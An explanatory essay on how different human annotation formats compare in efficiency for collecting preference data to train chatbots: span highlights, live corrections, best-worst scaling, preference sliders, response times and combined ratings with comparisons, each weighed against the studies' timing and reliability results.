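Annotators who judge long texts spend most of their time reading, and the reading takes the same time whether they give one answer or several. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 for the slowest.

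Suppose it takes 110 seconds to read two chatbot replies and 10 to choose between them. An extra question that takes 6 seconds adds 5% to the time, so it is worth asking if it adds more than 5% to the information. If it doubles the information, the project needs half as many pairs and saves 47% of the annotators' time. By comparison, choosing better pairs reduced the number of labels needed by about a third in Muldrew and colleagues' test on film reviews. But if annotators were comparing two circles, which take 2 seconds to look at and 2 to choose between, the same extra question would make each query two and a half times as long.

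### Marking good and bad passages

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested asking annotators for more than a choice between two long replies. Four annotators read a question, a source document and two replies from a small chatbot. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better reply. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone.

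The chatbot then rewrote each reply, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version counted as better than the one before, so the two versions formed a training pair. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per reply, so two replies gave 9.4 such pairs, or 10.4 with the annotator's own choice. The annotators' time per training pair fell from 419 seconds to 44.

CH-Wang and colleagues warn against only counting pairs, since some types may be more useful than others. Also, nobody checked that each edit was an improvement. The researchers therefore trained the chatbot on different sets of pairs and had people compare the results. The table gives the Elo scores.

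| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 0 | 1383 |
| Annotators' choices between two replies | 277 | 1465 |
| Original reply and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original reply and final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, reduced set | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The chatbot trained on the full set of edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on plain choices, which means that people would prefer its replies about 73% of the time. The reduced set of edits did almost as well as the full one, so most of the gain did not come from having more pairs. Two versions that differ in one corrected passage may show the chatbot more clearly what to change than two unrelated replies do.

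The size of the gain is uncertain because people made only 263 comparisons across all the chatbots, and the 95% interval for the 169-point gap runs from 4 to 247. The experiment also had no chatbot that rewrote its replies without human feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the annotators' highlights rather than the rewriting itself.

### Correcting a reply

In Yang, Liu and colleagues' *onPanda* (2026), annotators correct a reply as they read it. At the first wrong word, they pick a replacement from the chatbot's 20 most likely continuations or type their own. The tool deletes the rest of the reply, and the chatbot continues from the correction. Annotators repeat this until the reply is good enough, and the tool saves the earlier versions as examples of worse replies.

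Yang and colleagues compared onPanda with two other annotation tools, Argilla and POTATO. Three annotators worked on 21 requests to describe an image, seven with each tool. They then scored each tool's workload from 0 to 10 on an adapted NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| Task | Tool | Median time | Mean time | Training pairs per request | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors while reading | onPanda | 330 s | 516 s | 7.4 | 3.1 |
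| Rank four replies | Argilla | 336 s | 684 s | 6 | 5.4 |
| Edit one reply by hand | POTATO | 681 s | 711 s | 0.95 | 6.8 |

One annotator said they had to "hold a very long context in mind" when ranking. But the workload scores come from only three people, all employed by the company that built onPanda, though none had helped develop it. The tools also had different interfaces, so the test can't isolate the effect of correcting. The researchers have not yet tested whether chatbots learn more from these corrections than from ordinary comparisons. They expect the time savings to shrink when a reply has many errors, because each error needs its own correction.

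### Best and worst, or a full ranking

In best–worst scaling, the annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices give the order of every pair except B and C, or five of the six pairs, while a full ranking gives all six.

These pairs are not as informative as five or six separate comparisons, because one mistake can affect several of them. An annotator who misreads D and wrongly calls it the worst may get all three of its pairs wrong. The number of possible answers gives an upper limit on the information:

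| Answer | Items to read | Possible answers | Maximum information | Maximum per item read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Preference between two on a five-step scale | 2 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 12 | 3.6 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits |

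Ratings can provide the most information per item, but in practice they provide much less if annotators use the scale inconsistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested this with 3,207 words and short phrases. Online workers either rated how positive each term was, from −4 to 4, or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

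The researchers split the answers into two halves and measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed. With ten answers per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term, 30% as many as rating required. However, each answer involved reading four terms, so workers read 12 terms for every 10 they would have read when rating. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but with long chatbot replies, best–worst scaling would mean 20% more reading for the same reliability. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure time or mental effort.

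*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* describes designs that score 50 items with only 50 best–worst queries. The format also seems simple enough for young children, at least with pictures. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) had 73 children aged five and six judge how trustworthy faces looked, and concluded that best–worst scaling measured the children's impressions better than rating did.

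Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) compared best–worst scaling with full rankings in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. In three experiments, 101, 100 and 148 people judged the importance of ten life values, such as achievement and tradition. For the ranking, they dragged all ten into order. For best–worst scaling, they picked the most and least important value in each of 11 sets of five or six. When people repeated the task minutes later, their best–worst answers were more consistent than their rankings.

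This may be partly because best–worst scaling asked for more answers, which lets random errors average out. Each value appeared six times in the best–worst sets and once in the ranking. With ten essays, an annotator would have to consider each essay six times instead of once, although most would be familiar after the first few sets.

A ranking makes fuller use of each reading. In the onPanda test, annotators ranked four replies in a median of 336 seconds, or 56 seconds for each of the six pairs. Ranking has less of an advantage with short items. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used lists of four words, rankings took slightly longer overall than single choices to reach the same accuracy.

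### Saying how much better

An annotator who has compared two items can also say how strong the preference is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people answer with a slider instead of a simple choice. The middle means no preference, and the ends, at −1 and 1, mean a strong preference for one of two robot movements. Without errors, the slider's position is

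$$\psi = \frac{u_A-u_B}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the difference in utility at which the person moves the slider all the way to one end. If someone puts A ahead of B by 0.5 and ahead of C by 0.9, then B must be ahead of C by 0.4. Simple choices would show only that A beats both. Because people differ in how readily they use the ends of the slider, the algorithm estimates $\beta$ along with the utilities.

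In two user studies with a robot that serves drinks, sliders helped the robot learn more effectively. The algorithm also chose which movements to show, so richer answers can be combined with active selection. But in the photograph study by Mantiuk and colleagues, marking the strength of a preference slowed people down without improving accuracy. Observers could judge the photographs quickly, so the extra decision took up a large share of their time.

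The strength of a preference can also help researchers decide which answers to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 "much better" answers out of 821 usable ones, because people had repeated those choices more consistently. This discarded almost two-thirds of the usable answers because of a repeat test with 75 comparisons, in which the difference in consistency between strong and slight preferences could have been due to chance.

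*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the choices and ranks them by strength of preference. Its reward model learns to predict a larger difference in utility for pairs where the annotator's preference was stronger. The method can limit comparisons of strength to one annotator's answers, so it doesn't matter if some people say "clearly better" more readily than others. Feng and colleagues seek similar information by asking which of two pairs is easier to tell apart.

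Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot replies judged by 227 crowdworkers, four per pair. Adding how strongly the workers said they preferred a reply raised the reward model's score on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring strength by agreement among the four workers instead raised the score by 3.0 points, and the model then needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. Measuring agreement requires no extra reading if a project already collects several answers per pair. Otherwise, three more people have to read every pair, which would add far more reading than the 30% reduction saves.

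### Response time

Software can record how long an answer takes without asking the annotator anything. Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives these formulas for the chance of choosing A and the average decision time:

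$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Here $v$ is the difference in utility, $a$ is the amount of evidence the person requires, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For an exact tie, the average time is $a^2$. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with every difference in utility multiplied by $2a$. With $a = 2$ and time in seconds, the model predicts:

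| Difference on the Bradley–Terry scale | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 s |
| 4 | 98% | 1.9 s |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 s |

When the difference grows from 4 to 6, people's choices barely change, but their decision time falls by about a third. Response times are therefore most useful for obvious pairs, where choices reveal little about the size of the difference, and they add little for near ties.

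In simulations of people based on three sets of real choices and response times, an algorithm that used both choices and times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices, given the same total answering time. It also beat a method that concentrated on near ties, which take longer to answer. Because the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, these tests don't show how well the method would work with people who get distracted.

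Response times could also help when annotators have different tastes. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer reply A by 6 units and 60% prefer reply B by 2. The average preference favours A by 1.2 units, but only 47% of choices go to A, so a Bradley–Terry model would rank B higher. A's supporters answer more quickly, which shows that their preference is stronger.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weighted each choice according to how long it took. They proved that with enough answers, this recovers the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. The method worked on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. A model that used only the choices kept a systematic error.

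The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. If some people are simply hasty, the method will overestimate the strength of their preferences. The method also assumes that equally quick answers from different people reflect equally strong preferences, which is hard to verify.

Response time worked poorly in Kaufmann and colleagues' test on chatbot replies, even though they compared times only within each worker's answers. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because workers also had to state how strong their preference was and give reasons. Also, if a pair of replies takes two minutes to read, small differences in length or attention can easily hide a two-second difference in decision time. Response time is therefore most promising for short items, while the other additions to an answer are most useful for long ones.

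### Fitting ratings and comparisons together

An annotator who has read two replies can also rate each of them. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, fit both kinds of answer in a single model. The comparisons follow the Thurstone model, and the ratings follow

$$a\,m_{ik}+b=q_i+\text{noise}$$

where $m_{ik}$ is annotator $k$'s rating of item $i$, $q_i$ is the item's utility, and $a$ and $b$ convert ratings to the utility scale. The model finds the values that make all the ratings and comparisons together most probable. It also estimates $c$, the noise in ratings relative to the noise in comparisons.

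Comparisons are good for ordering similar items, while ratings can put items on a common scale even if nobody has compared them. Suppose annotators compare ten replies about carpets with each other and ten replies about tax law with each other. These comparisons order the replies within each group but can't show which group is better. If the tax replies are rated 1.2 points higher on average, and each point corresponds to 1.5 units of utility, the model places them 1.8 units higher on average.

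This takes few ratings because errors average out over the group. With two ratings of each reply and a typical error of 0.8 points per rating, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.25 points, or 0.38 units of utility. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, the ratings that anchored the scale took only about 7 of the 115 hours.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested their model on data from Shah and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages from photographs. The comparisons formed groups with no links between them, so they couldn't produce a single scale. Combining them with ratings gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ages, compared with 0.89 for ratings alone. In two sets of image and video tests where comparisons already linked all the items, adding ratings hardly changed the scores.

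Mixing the formats can also make results worse if one is much less accurate. For spelling mistakes, ratings alone had a smaller error than the combined model. The model assumes that each extra rating point represents the same difference in utility. This assumption fitted the image and video data well except at the low end of quality, where comparisons showed larger differences than ratings.

Which format was noisier depended on the data set. Ratings were 50% noisier than comparisons for compressed videos and 24% noisier for one set of distorted images, but 20% less noisy for another. Like Shah and colleagues, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore recommend piloting both formats and then using the less noisy one.

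That rule doesn't account for the time each task takes. In the image test that timed both tasks, a rating took 7.7 seconds and a comparison took 3.4. By the earlier calculation for near ties in a large set, comparing at those speeds is more efficient unless ratings are less than 83% as noisy as comparisons.
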